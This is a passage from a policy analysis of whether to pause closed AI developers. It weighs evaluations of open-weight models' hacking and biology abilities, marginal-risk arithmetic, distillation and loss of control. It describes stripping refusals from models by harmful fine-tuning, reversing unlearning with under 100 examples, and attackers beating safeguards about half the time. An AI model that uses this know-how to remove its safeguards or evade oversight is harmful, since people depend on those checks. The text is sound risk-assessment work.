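| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack; machines are patched | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; step 21 of 23 at best |
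| Zero Energy | No planted route and no weakness known to the reviewers | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

Both models had the same agent software and hacking tools, and neither had internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's online service. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens.

A successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs, which outnumbered the successful ones by more than two to one even on Doing Life. A failed run may also last longer than a successful one. Still, the cost is unlikely to stop anyone with a serious reason to attack a company.

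Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent, and with 2 in 10, from about 3 to 56 percent. The average number of steps reached is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, and the two models' averages are also close. "Comparable" is a fair description, but AISI acknowledges that it can't rule out modest differences.

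The failures on Zero Energy also leave some doubt, because a model that succeeded in one attempt out of ten would still fail 12 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much less likely to be close to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the range in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

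If the threshold is the ability to attack networks as well as Mythos 5 did in June, an official can be fairly confident that a published model has reached it. If the threshold is what the two Astra models did on Zero Energy, an official can be fairly confident that Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, has not reached it. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

The December tests did not cover exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest in July, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can write the complete browser exploits that its predecessor couldn't. The most direct figures for that skill come from Moonshot.

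### What Moonshot's data removal can prove

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before it published the weights. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but kept the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

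Comparing two versions of the same model is a sensible way to measure the effect of filtering, and only Moonshot could do it because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. The filtered model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. If the test is sound, removing the data reduced the model's hacking ability.

That doesn't mean the model is below any threshold. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tasks are or whether 81 percent is a dangerous score. The filtered model also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Even with the data removed, then, the release raised the level of hacking ability publicly available from Kimi models. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 used this filtered model.

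Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company can keep to that aim and still publish a model above the threshold if a closed model has already crossed it. A triggered pause is meant for that situation, because it begins when a closed developer crosses the threshold.

Moonshot's reduction of the model's cyber ability may also be reversible. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot trained further, so it probably keeps much of what Kimi K3 knew about security. Moonshot's scores describe the model as the company finished it. An attacker could fine-tune it on cyber data, and the published comparison doesn't show how much ability that would restore. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank but treats the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report. An official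 could reasonably accept the announcement as evidence that Moonshot tried to reduce the ability, but rely on other tests to decide whether the model is dangerous.

### Testing for harmful fine-tuning

OpenAI published the first full example of a test that includes harmful fine-tuning in August 2025, while deciding whether to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates measure only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

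OpenAI's researchers therefore played the attacker, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model of that quality from scratch. First they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI kept these versions private.

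OpenAI used its closed model o3 as a stand-in for its High threshold. It had already judged o3 to be below that threshold in both areas, so a harmful version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 should be below it too. The version of o3 used in the comparison had no refusals, to represent an attacker who had got around the safeguards. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

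Overall, the harmful version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The team tested cybersecurity with hacking-competition puzzles and five simulated networks. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI released the model partly on that basis.

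The design has some weaknesses. OpenAI was testing its own model against its own threshold and had an interest in the answer. The argument also depends on o3 being safely below the threshold and on the tests ranking models in order of their real danger. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the rival open-weight models could do at their worst. This erred on the side of caution for OpenAI's decision, because it may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But it could falsely reassure an official who wants to know whether any published model has crossed the threshold, because the rivals could have been closer to it than their scores suggest.

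Some developers have since done more before publishing weights, though public accounts don't describe anything as thorough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, and published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another cyber test. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. AISI and CAISI published their first results for Kimi K3 before its weights were out. No public study appears to have repeated OpenAI's design on the leading open-weight models of 2026.

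That is a serious gap, because further training can improve a published model a great deal. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing for the later stages. Few attackers could do the same. But the new model got better at hacking even though Moonshot had removed cyber data, which fits Wallace and colleagues' warning that training for harmless purposes, such as general science or security work, can also produce dangerous abilities. An institute that has the weights can run its own worst-case test without asking the developer, and should repeat it when fine-tuning methods improve.

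### Biology

There is much less public evidence about biology. SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, one of the few outside tests of a leading open-weight model from 2026, found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. The model didn't refuse any of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The Next Web adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, so Z.ai has no stated threshold to compare the result with.

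A gap of a few months doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help a novice create a biological threat. A model can answer written questions well but be less useful when an experiment goes wrong. For example, OpenAI's harmful version of gpt-oss did very well on written biology questions but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. That result is more than a year old, and today's open-weight models may not have the same weakness.

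The government institutes have published little that would help. CAISI's assessment of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, but its published results include no test of biological misuse. AISI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models are about cyber skills. The institutes may well have tested for biological misuse privately, since attackers could use a public result to choose which model to download. An official should ask them for a confidential briefing before concluding that nobody knows whether a published model has reached the threshold.

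By August 2025, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. That was about 16 months ago, and the longest of the usual estimates puts open-weight models about ten months behind closed ones. A published model may therefore have reached the same level some time ago. This inference relies on an average lag, so it is a reason to test published models soon but can't replace the test.

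Data filtering is also no guarantee that an open-weight model is below the threshold. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology data in parts of gpt-oss's early training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a more favourable assessment of filtering as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. That may be consistent with the gpt-oss result, because a model can still learn a lot from half the material. An official would need to know how much data a developer removed, and see test results, before giving it credit for filtering.

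### Errors in both directions

A published model can look safer than it is if testers don't draw out its full abilities. An attacker might use better agent software, make more attempts or fine-tune the model. An experienced hacker could also work alongside the model and correct it when it gets stuck, which a test of fully autonomous attacks doesn't measure. Extra effort doesn't always improve the score, though. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of a model answer biology questions and took the most common answer, but this didn't help.

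Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, especially when people treat a simulated network as a defended one. The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders planted a route for the attacker to find. The two Doing Life ranges are better protected, but they also have planted routes and nobody responding to attacks. A noisy attack that reaches step 20 in a simulation might have ended at step 5 in a company whose staff noticed it. Even the Zero Energy result may overstate GPT-6.2 Astra's ability, since Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

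The lack of defenders on a test network matters less when an institute compares two models on it, because both have the same advantage. The tests therefore give better support to the claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro attacks networks about as well as Mythos 5 than to the claim that either could break into a real company. If a closed model's result on that network triggered the pause, the official mainly needs the comparison. If the law defines the threshold by real-world harm, the institute also has to estimate how many of the attacks would succeed against an active defence, which the public tests of the Kimi models don't include.

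An official who wrongly thinks that no published model has reached the threshold will expect too much from a release pause and may tell hospitals and utilities that they still have months to prepare. An official who wrongly thinks that one has reached it may drop a pause that would have kept a dangerous ability out of public hands. The institute should therefore report what the published model did as released and, separately, what it did after the institute's best attempt at harmful fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version crosses the threshold, the official also needs to know what the fine-tuning cost, because that determines how many attackers could afford it.

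## Working out the marginal risk

Once testing has shown what published models can do, the official has to estimate a closed model's marginal risk, which is the risk to society with the release minus the risk without it. The risk without the release depends on the baseline, which includes published models, older tools such as search engines, and existing defences. Opponents of a pause argue that stopping a new closed model achieves little if the model would add little risk beyond that baseline.

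### How the idea developed

Researchers first used marginal risk to ask whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes an early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, which urged people to compare open models with closed models or with older technologies. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned that advice into six steps based on threat modelling in computer security, and tried them on two kinds of misuse.

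| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Attackers range from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
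| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own use of the tools | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images and several incidents of clear harm |
| Ease of new defences | AI can help defenders find flaws and spot attacks | Nobody can recall the models, but authorities can act against specialised versions and the images |
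| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies did not complete them all. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the missing steps did not make them wrong.

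The result for software flaws is nearly three years old and shouldn't reassure anyone today. It covered one cyber threat, and Kapoor and colleagues complained that people often lump different threats together. Published models can now complete attacks on some simulated company networks without help, so these attacks need their own analysis.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took up the idea in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency received 332 public comments before writing the report. Many of the commenters who urged it to focus on marginal risk, such as Meta and the hosting platform GitHub, had a commercial interest in open models. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security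 also supported the approach.

NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed weights. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models. Finally, future open models must add to the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA admitted that few risks could be shown to meet all three conditions, because researchers mostly study models after release, when it is too late to withhold them.

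NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time but might later. In its *Recommendations* chapter, it advised considering intervention once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Kapoor and colleagues had acknowledged that their six steps offer no way to weigh risks against benefits. An official considering a pause needs to weigh both, because withholding a closed model from attackers also withholds it from hospitals, researchers and security teams.

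All this work is about the risk an open model adds when closed models already exist. To assess a pause on closed developers, we need to know how much risk a closed model adds when open models are already public. The calculation still subtracts the baseline risk, but the baseline now includes the published model.

### A worked example

Suppose an average attacker can do 60 units of damage with the best published model and 100 with a stronger closed one. The units are made up. The closed model's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, who then fall back on the published model. With both models available, the average damage is

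0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64.

If the developer withdraws the closed model, all the attackers use the published one and the average falls to 60. The withdrawal removes 4 units, or about 6 percent of the risk. If there were no published model, the closed one would give attackers an average of 10 units, and withdrawing it would remove all 10.

In general, the reduction is

p × (C − O),

where p is the share of attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards, C is the damage they can do with the closed model and O is the damage they can do with the published one. The answer changes a lot with the inputs.

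| Situation | Damage with the closed service | Damage after withdrawal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| No published model | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Much weaker published model (10 units) | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Published model as strong as the closed one | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Safeguards stop only half of attackers | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Thieves have stolen the closed weights and shared them | 100 | 100 | 0 |

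A pause removes more risk when the developer's safeguards are weak, and this is easy to overlook. A developer may report that its safeguards block nine harmful requests in ten, but an attacker can try again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is for prompt injection, in which attackers write inputs designed to defeat the safeguards, and protections against weapons requests may hold up better. If the same rate applied here, a pause would remove 20 units instead of 4.

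The example assumes that the published model's own safeguards provide no protection, which is realistic against a determined attacker. Developers have tried "unlearning" techniques, which are meant to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model, but the same update cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed them.

If thieves take the closed weights and share them, attackers can remove the safeguards and do 100 units of damage each. Withdrawing the developer's service then achieves nothing. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

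Even a small chance of theft changes which kind of pause is worth having. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody steals and shares the weights, whether or not the developer releases the model. Expected damage is then 67.6 units with a release. A pause on release lowers it to 64, because thieves can still take the finished model. A pause on training, begun before the model exists, lowers it to 60. In this example, the training pause removes about twice as much risk as the release pause.

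The order of release also affects how much risk each developer seems to cause. If the published model comes first, it adds 60 units of risk and the closed model adds 4. If the closed model comes first, it adds 10 and the published model adds 54. The total is 64 either way. A closed developer that releases second can truthfully say that its model adds only 4 units, but the figure is that low because somebody else has already published a dangerous model.

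### Applying it to real attacks

Nobody can look up C and O, and test scores are a poor measure of damage. A model with 60 percent of another's score may do 60 percent of the damage, or none if it always fails before the last step.

The official should therefore estimate the risk separately for each kind of target. Against small company networks with basic protection, where Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5, C and O are nearly equal, so withholding a closed model as capable as Mythos 5 would remove almost no risk. Against networks as well protected as Zero Energy, O may be close to zero, so withholding a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could remove nearly all the risk that AI adds. Averaging the two estimates would hide this possible reduction, which is the main reason to pause.

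The baseline also changes during a pause. If open-weight developers raised the published model from 60 to 90 units in that time, the reduction in the original example would shrink from 4 to 1. An official should forecast how quickly open-weight models will improve and use that to estimate the reduction at both the start and the end of the pause.

### When every release looks harmless

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises risk by less than 5 percent. Twelve releases in a row that each raise it by 4 percent would all pass, but together they would raise it by 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way even if each one looks acceptable.

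Ten attempts at a simulated attack are also far too few to detect increases this small. A tester could call each of the twelve models comparable to the one before it and be slightly wrong each time.

The objection doesn't apply to releases that only duplicate an existing model, since these add no risk however many there are. Better defences can also lower the total risk between releases. But where the increases are real, they are a reason to pause developers as well as to block releases. An official who declines to stop twelve increases of 4 percent each has accepted a compounded increase of 60 percent.

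One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novices against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses the same date. With a fixed baseline, a developer cannot get a model under the threshold by pointing to a rival's recent release, and the twelfth release in the example would show the full 60 percent increase.

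A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, is less useful for predicting what a pause would achieve. A closed model might be far more capable than those tools and still offer nothing beyond what an open-weight model published last month can do. The closed model would be dangerous, but withholding it would not reduce misuse much.

Regulators could instead set a cumulative limit on the increase from all releases together. With a limit of 20 percent, the first four releases would pass, because they add 17 percent between them, and the fifth would fail. But somebody would have to keep a tally across every developer and country. Developers would also have a reason to rush their releases, because the fifth would be blocked even though its model added no more than the first. Errors in the tally could be large. If each estimate of 4 percent could be 3 points too high or too low, and all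 the errors were in the same direction, the true increase after twelve releases could be anywhere from 13 to 125 percent.

An absolute threshold avoids these calculations because it depends only on whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. This approach fits NTIA's warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one. Its weakness is that it applies equally to the first and tenth models over the line, even if the tenth makes no difference to attackers. It also doesn't account for increases in risk below the line.

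The absolute threshold is the best trigger for a pause, because a developer can't escape it by citing what others have done. The marginal estimate is more useful for deciding what the pause should cover. If a comparable model is already public, the estimate may show that pausing release would do little to reduce misuse. This wouldn't weaken the finding that the closed model is dangerous.

### Models that fail in different ways

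The worked example has only one closed model, but a triggered pause would apply to several. Suppose there are two, each worth 100 units to an attacker, with safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten. If the same attackers get past both sets of safeguards, withdrawing one model doesn't reduce the risk, because they move to the other, but withdrawing both reduces it by 4 units.

If the safeguards fail independently, 19 percent of attackers get past at least one set, and the average damage is 67.6 units. Withdrawing one model reduces that average by 3.6 units, and withdrawing both reduces it by 7.6. With five such models, withdrawing one reduces the average by only 2.6 units, while withdrawing all five reduces it by 16.4. Each company could correctly say that pausing it alone would achieve little, yet pausing all five would prevent more damage than the five separate estimates combined. The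 official should therefore calculate the effect of pausing all the companies together.

A closed model can also add risk when its average score only equals the published model's, because the two may have different strengths. For example, if an attack has two stages, the published model might succeed at the first 90 percent of the time and at the second 10 percent of the time, while the closed model does the reverse. Either model alone would complete the attack 9 percent of the time, but an attacker who used each model for the stage it does well would complete it 81 percent of the time.

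A stronger closed model could be dangerous in combination with an open-weight one even if most of what it can do is already freely available. In July 2026, for example, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network but could not complete a browser exploit. An attacker might use it for most of an operation and ask a closed model for help only with the exploit. That request might look innocent. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching software for flaws isn't necessarily misuse and that developers would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.

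### Cheaper and easier access

A release can increase risk without adding new capabilities if it lets more people use existing ones. Opponents of a pause often overlook this because they ask only whether a model can do something new. If 100 attackers can each do 60 units of damage, the total is 6,000. A model that is no more capable, but cheap and convenient enough to attract another 100 attackers, raises the total to 12,000, even though the average damage per attacker stays the same.

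Skilled people could already make sexual images with Photoshop, for example, but once somebody fine-tuned an open model for the purpose, people without the skill could too. OpenAI allows for this when deciding which dangers to track. It counts a harm as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, at the same cost or in the hands of the same kind of attacker.

Ease of access can count for or against a pause on closed models. A closed service may suit unskilled attackers better, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and technical knowledge to run. For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). But they add that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and share the result with people who could not have done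 it themselves. Hosting companies also rent out open-weight models cheaply. The official needs to know how many attackers would give up if the closed model were unavailable, which capability tests can't measure.

### Harms that published models do not replace

Subtracting the risk that open-weight models already pose assumes that one model can substitute for another, which isn't true of loss of control. Suppose two closed developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model in a given year. Whether or not weaker open-weight models are public, the chance that at least one developer loses control is 1.99 percent, and stopping either developer cuts it to 1 percent.

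The best-known analyses of marginal risk leave out loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. Both exclusions make sense in work about open models. But a finding of low marginal risk from either method applies only to the harms examined, so it is not evidence against a pause intended to prevent loss of control.

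The same limit applies to other harms that begin inside a company. An employee can misuse a model before release, or the developer can use it to speed up research on more dangerous successors. An equally capable public model would not undo that speedup.

### What developers' own frameworks allow

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the biology threshold, but the safeguards it requires can depend on what rivals release. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (Critical is the higher level) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's,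 and share information to show that they are.

The last of these conditions is easy to meet when the rival has published its weights, because attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and almost any protection on a closed service is stronger. The condition on overall risk therefore has to be the main constraint. In the original example, suppose the closed developer relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped only half of attackers. Its service would still be better protected than the published model, but average damage would rise from 64 to 80 units, an increase of 25 percent. If the published model were as capable as the closed one, relaxing the safeguards would not increase the damage.

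OpenAI summarised the clause as meaning it "may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, so the company judges its own effect on overall risk while under pressure from competitors. There is still a reasonable case for some flexibility. Strict safeguards can block defenders, as they did when Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to investigate an attack, and that harm is harder to justify if attackers already have an equally good model.

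The clause is hardest to defend for AI self-improvement, another area in which OpenAI tracks High and Critical capability. A rival's careless release doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to let its own model speed up AI research. The condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards because of such a release, provided the company applies that condition to loss of control as well as misuse.

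The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to rate Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Other developers have used similar reasoning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's thresholds that month depended on whether a model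 would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a comparable published model could arguably keep a new one below the line. Companies revise these documents often, so an official should get the current versions before designing a pause.

Open-weight developers have their own version of the argument. Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI jointly wrote a framework (Tse et al.) that bases pre-release checks on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model beyond the frontier gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, a model level with it gets standard tests, and a model well below it gets lighter checks. This saves effort on models that add little risk. But as closed models improve, open-weight models can become more dangerous each year and still count as well below the frontier.

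The two approaches could reinforce each other. A closed developer's advance could qualify an open-weight model for lighter checks, and the publication of that model could then give the closed developer grounds to relax its safeguards. Tse and colleagues would limit this by suspending any release that crosses an absolute red line, and they tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI limits it through its condition on overall risk. Both limits depend on a company being willing to find that its own model exceeds them.

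## Estimating what a pause on closed developers delays

The official needs a separate estimate for each of three dangers, because a pause on closed developers would affect them to very different degrees. A pause would do almost nothing about misuse that published models already make possible. It might delay the arrival of more capable models, but how long depends on how fast open-weight developers can build them on their own. It would also lower the chance that a company loses control of a frontier model during training or internal use.

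### Misuse that is already possible

Much ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless, editing his own CV on the server he was attacking from, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. Uren thought that by June 2026, when researchers published the case, the man could have got as much help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine.

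A pause ordered that month would not have hindered him, so the official can put this part of the estimate at roughly zero, however long the pause lasts.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that, without a pause, closed developers would reach the next level of abilities, which nobody has published yet, in month 0, and open-weight developers would follow L months later. A pause of P months delays the closed developers by P months. Open-weight developers keep working, but a share d of their progress depends on closed developers' progress, because they copy outputs or methods. The pause therefore delays them by dP months, and they reach that level in month L + dP.

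Somebody has the ability as soon as either group does, so the pause delays its first arrival anywhere by

min(P, L + dP),

which means the smaller of the two. With a lag of six months, the results are as follows.

| Pause | d | Closed developers arrive | Open-weight developers arrive | Delay to first arrival | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Month 0 | Month 6 | – | Closed, by 6 months |
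| 6 months | 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months | Neither |
| 6 months | 0.5 | Month 6 | Month 9 | 6 months | Closed, by 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | Closed, by 6 months |
| 18 months | 0 | Month 18 | Month 6 | 6 months | Open-weight, by 12 months |
| 18 months | 0.5 | Month 18 | Month 15 | 15 months | Open-weight, by 3 months |
| 18 months | 1 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 18 months | Closed, by 6 months |

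A six-month pause delays first arrival by six months, whatever the value of d. But an attacker who wants a model without safeguards is waiting for the open-weight version, which the pause delays by only dP months. That is no delay if d is 0 and three months if d is 0.5.

The pause also shortens the period in which the ability is available only with safeguards, which lasts L − (1 − d)P months. During this period, security teams can use the closed model to find and repair flaws while most attackers have nothing as good. If d is 0, a six-month pause eliminates this period because the downloadable model still arrives in month 6. Defenders lose the six months they would have had with a guarded model. If only misuse mattered, and the closed model's safeguards worked well, that pause would be worse than none. A release pause could avoid this loss by letting selected defenders use the withheld model.

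An 18-month pause can put open-weight developers ahead. This happens if the pause lasts longer than L / (1 − d), which is six months if d is 0, 12 if d is 0.5 and 24 if d is 0.75. Each month of pause beyond that point delays first arrival by only d months.

The lag matters as much as d. With the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December, a six-month pause would delay first arrival by only three months if d were 0. Future lags may also be shorter than past ones. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, argues that every new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous ability takes less time than the fifth before it. If so, a pause that starts at a high threshold leaves less time before someone else reaches that ability.

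### How distillation works

Distillation is the most direct way for an open-weight developer to gain from a closed developer's progress. The open-weight developer sends the closed model many questions and tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. If the tasks take many steps, the training text can include the whole record of the work, including the closed model's mistakes and how it recovered from them.

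Copying a frontier model's skills is cheap because the copier doesn't have to search for good answers. A frontier developer teaches hard skills by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it pays for all thousand. A copier pays only for answers from a model that has already learned the skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington calls this free-riding on the reinforcement learning behind American frontier models.

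Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, has limits. The training data lacks any answers the closed service refuses to give, unless the copier gets past its filters. A model much smaller than its teacher also learns less from it, according to IFP, so a shortage of chips limits distillation as well as training from scratch. Distillation does not seem to take the copier past the original. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, from July 2026, Amodei writes that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

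Open-weight developers that use distillation, which here means training on a closed model's answers, can keep using the answers they collected before the pause. They can also collect more if the older closed models stay on sale. The pause therefore limits distillation only for abilities that no available closed model has yet.

### How much open-weight developers depend on closed ones

Nobody has measured d. IFP comes closest to giving a number. It puts the American lead over China at about eight months and cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven. If losing access to American outputs would delay Chinese developers by seven months, d would be about 0.4 for an 18-month pause. The estimate doesn't help with a six-month pause, because seven months is longer than the pause. American companies also have an interest in a high estimate because they want the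 government to act against distillation.

In the best-known accusation, reported by The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers who said there was no evidence for such claims, and some who credited the model's own technical innovations. A lack of public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because most of the records that could settle it would be private.

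Cyberattack skills offer a rough test, because Anthropic's filters should make them hard to copy. Yet Moonshot published a model that matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 came out, an ordinary lag. General coding and planning skills copied from closed models may have carried over to hacking, so d may be above 0 for this kind of attack, but it is probably well below 1.

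Open-weight developers can also copy methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following closely behind, using smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Testers have measured much shorter gaps in 2026. The article's estimate also combines the effects of chips and stolen advances, and a pause on American training would affect only the advances.

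*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that computing power drove most progress at the frontier, while shared methods and company secrets added only modestly. Methods mattered far more below the frontier, where the computing needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If that still holds, chips are the main obstacle for an open-weight developer trying to reach a new level first, and a pause on closed developers wouldn't change how many it has. But the study dates from February, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven progress since about the summer, so stolen research methods may now be more useful.

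There is also good evidence that open-weight developers have skill of their own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese laboratories that made up for a shortage of chips with their own algorithms and engineering. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also borrow from China, building products on Chinese open models. Price may explain some of this borrowing, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight developers only copy.

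All this makes values of d close to 0 or 1 unlikely but leaves a wide range between them. An official planning against misuse should choose a low value, such as 0.2, because a high one could lead defenders to count on time they may not get. At 0.2, a six-month pause would delay the downloadable model by about five weeks.

The share is also unlikely to stay constant. Early in a pause, open-weight developers can still learn from closed models already on sale, but once they catch up, they have nothing stronger to copy. A short pause may therefore hardly slow them, while a long one may slow them more than the early months suggest.

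### Withholding a model or halting its training

Keeping a finished model private prevents distillation, but the company can still use it to build a stronger one, thieves can steal the weights, and rivals can learn about the methods from staff or leaks. The company can release the model the day the pause ends, and others can then start copying it.

If the company never trains the model, others can't copy its outputs or steal its weights. Halting the research behind it also leaves fewer new methods for others to adopt. A halt to training and research should therefore slow open-weight developers more than a halt to release would, which means a higher d.

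A release pause also loses its effect sooner, because the company can keep training internally and have a much stronger model ready by the time the pause ends. The official would have delayed one level of ability but not the next, unless a new pause followed.

The type of trigger limits what a pause can delay. If a developer finds an ability in a model it has already trained, a pause cannot delay the first arrival of that ability. A release pause can still keep it from the public, and a training pause can keep rivals from reaching it or stop the first developer from going further. The formula then applies to public release or to the next level of ability, and the official should say which.

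### Loss of control inside the companies
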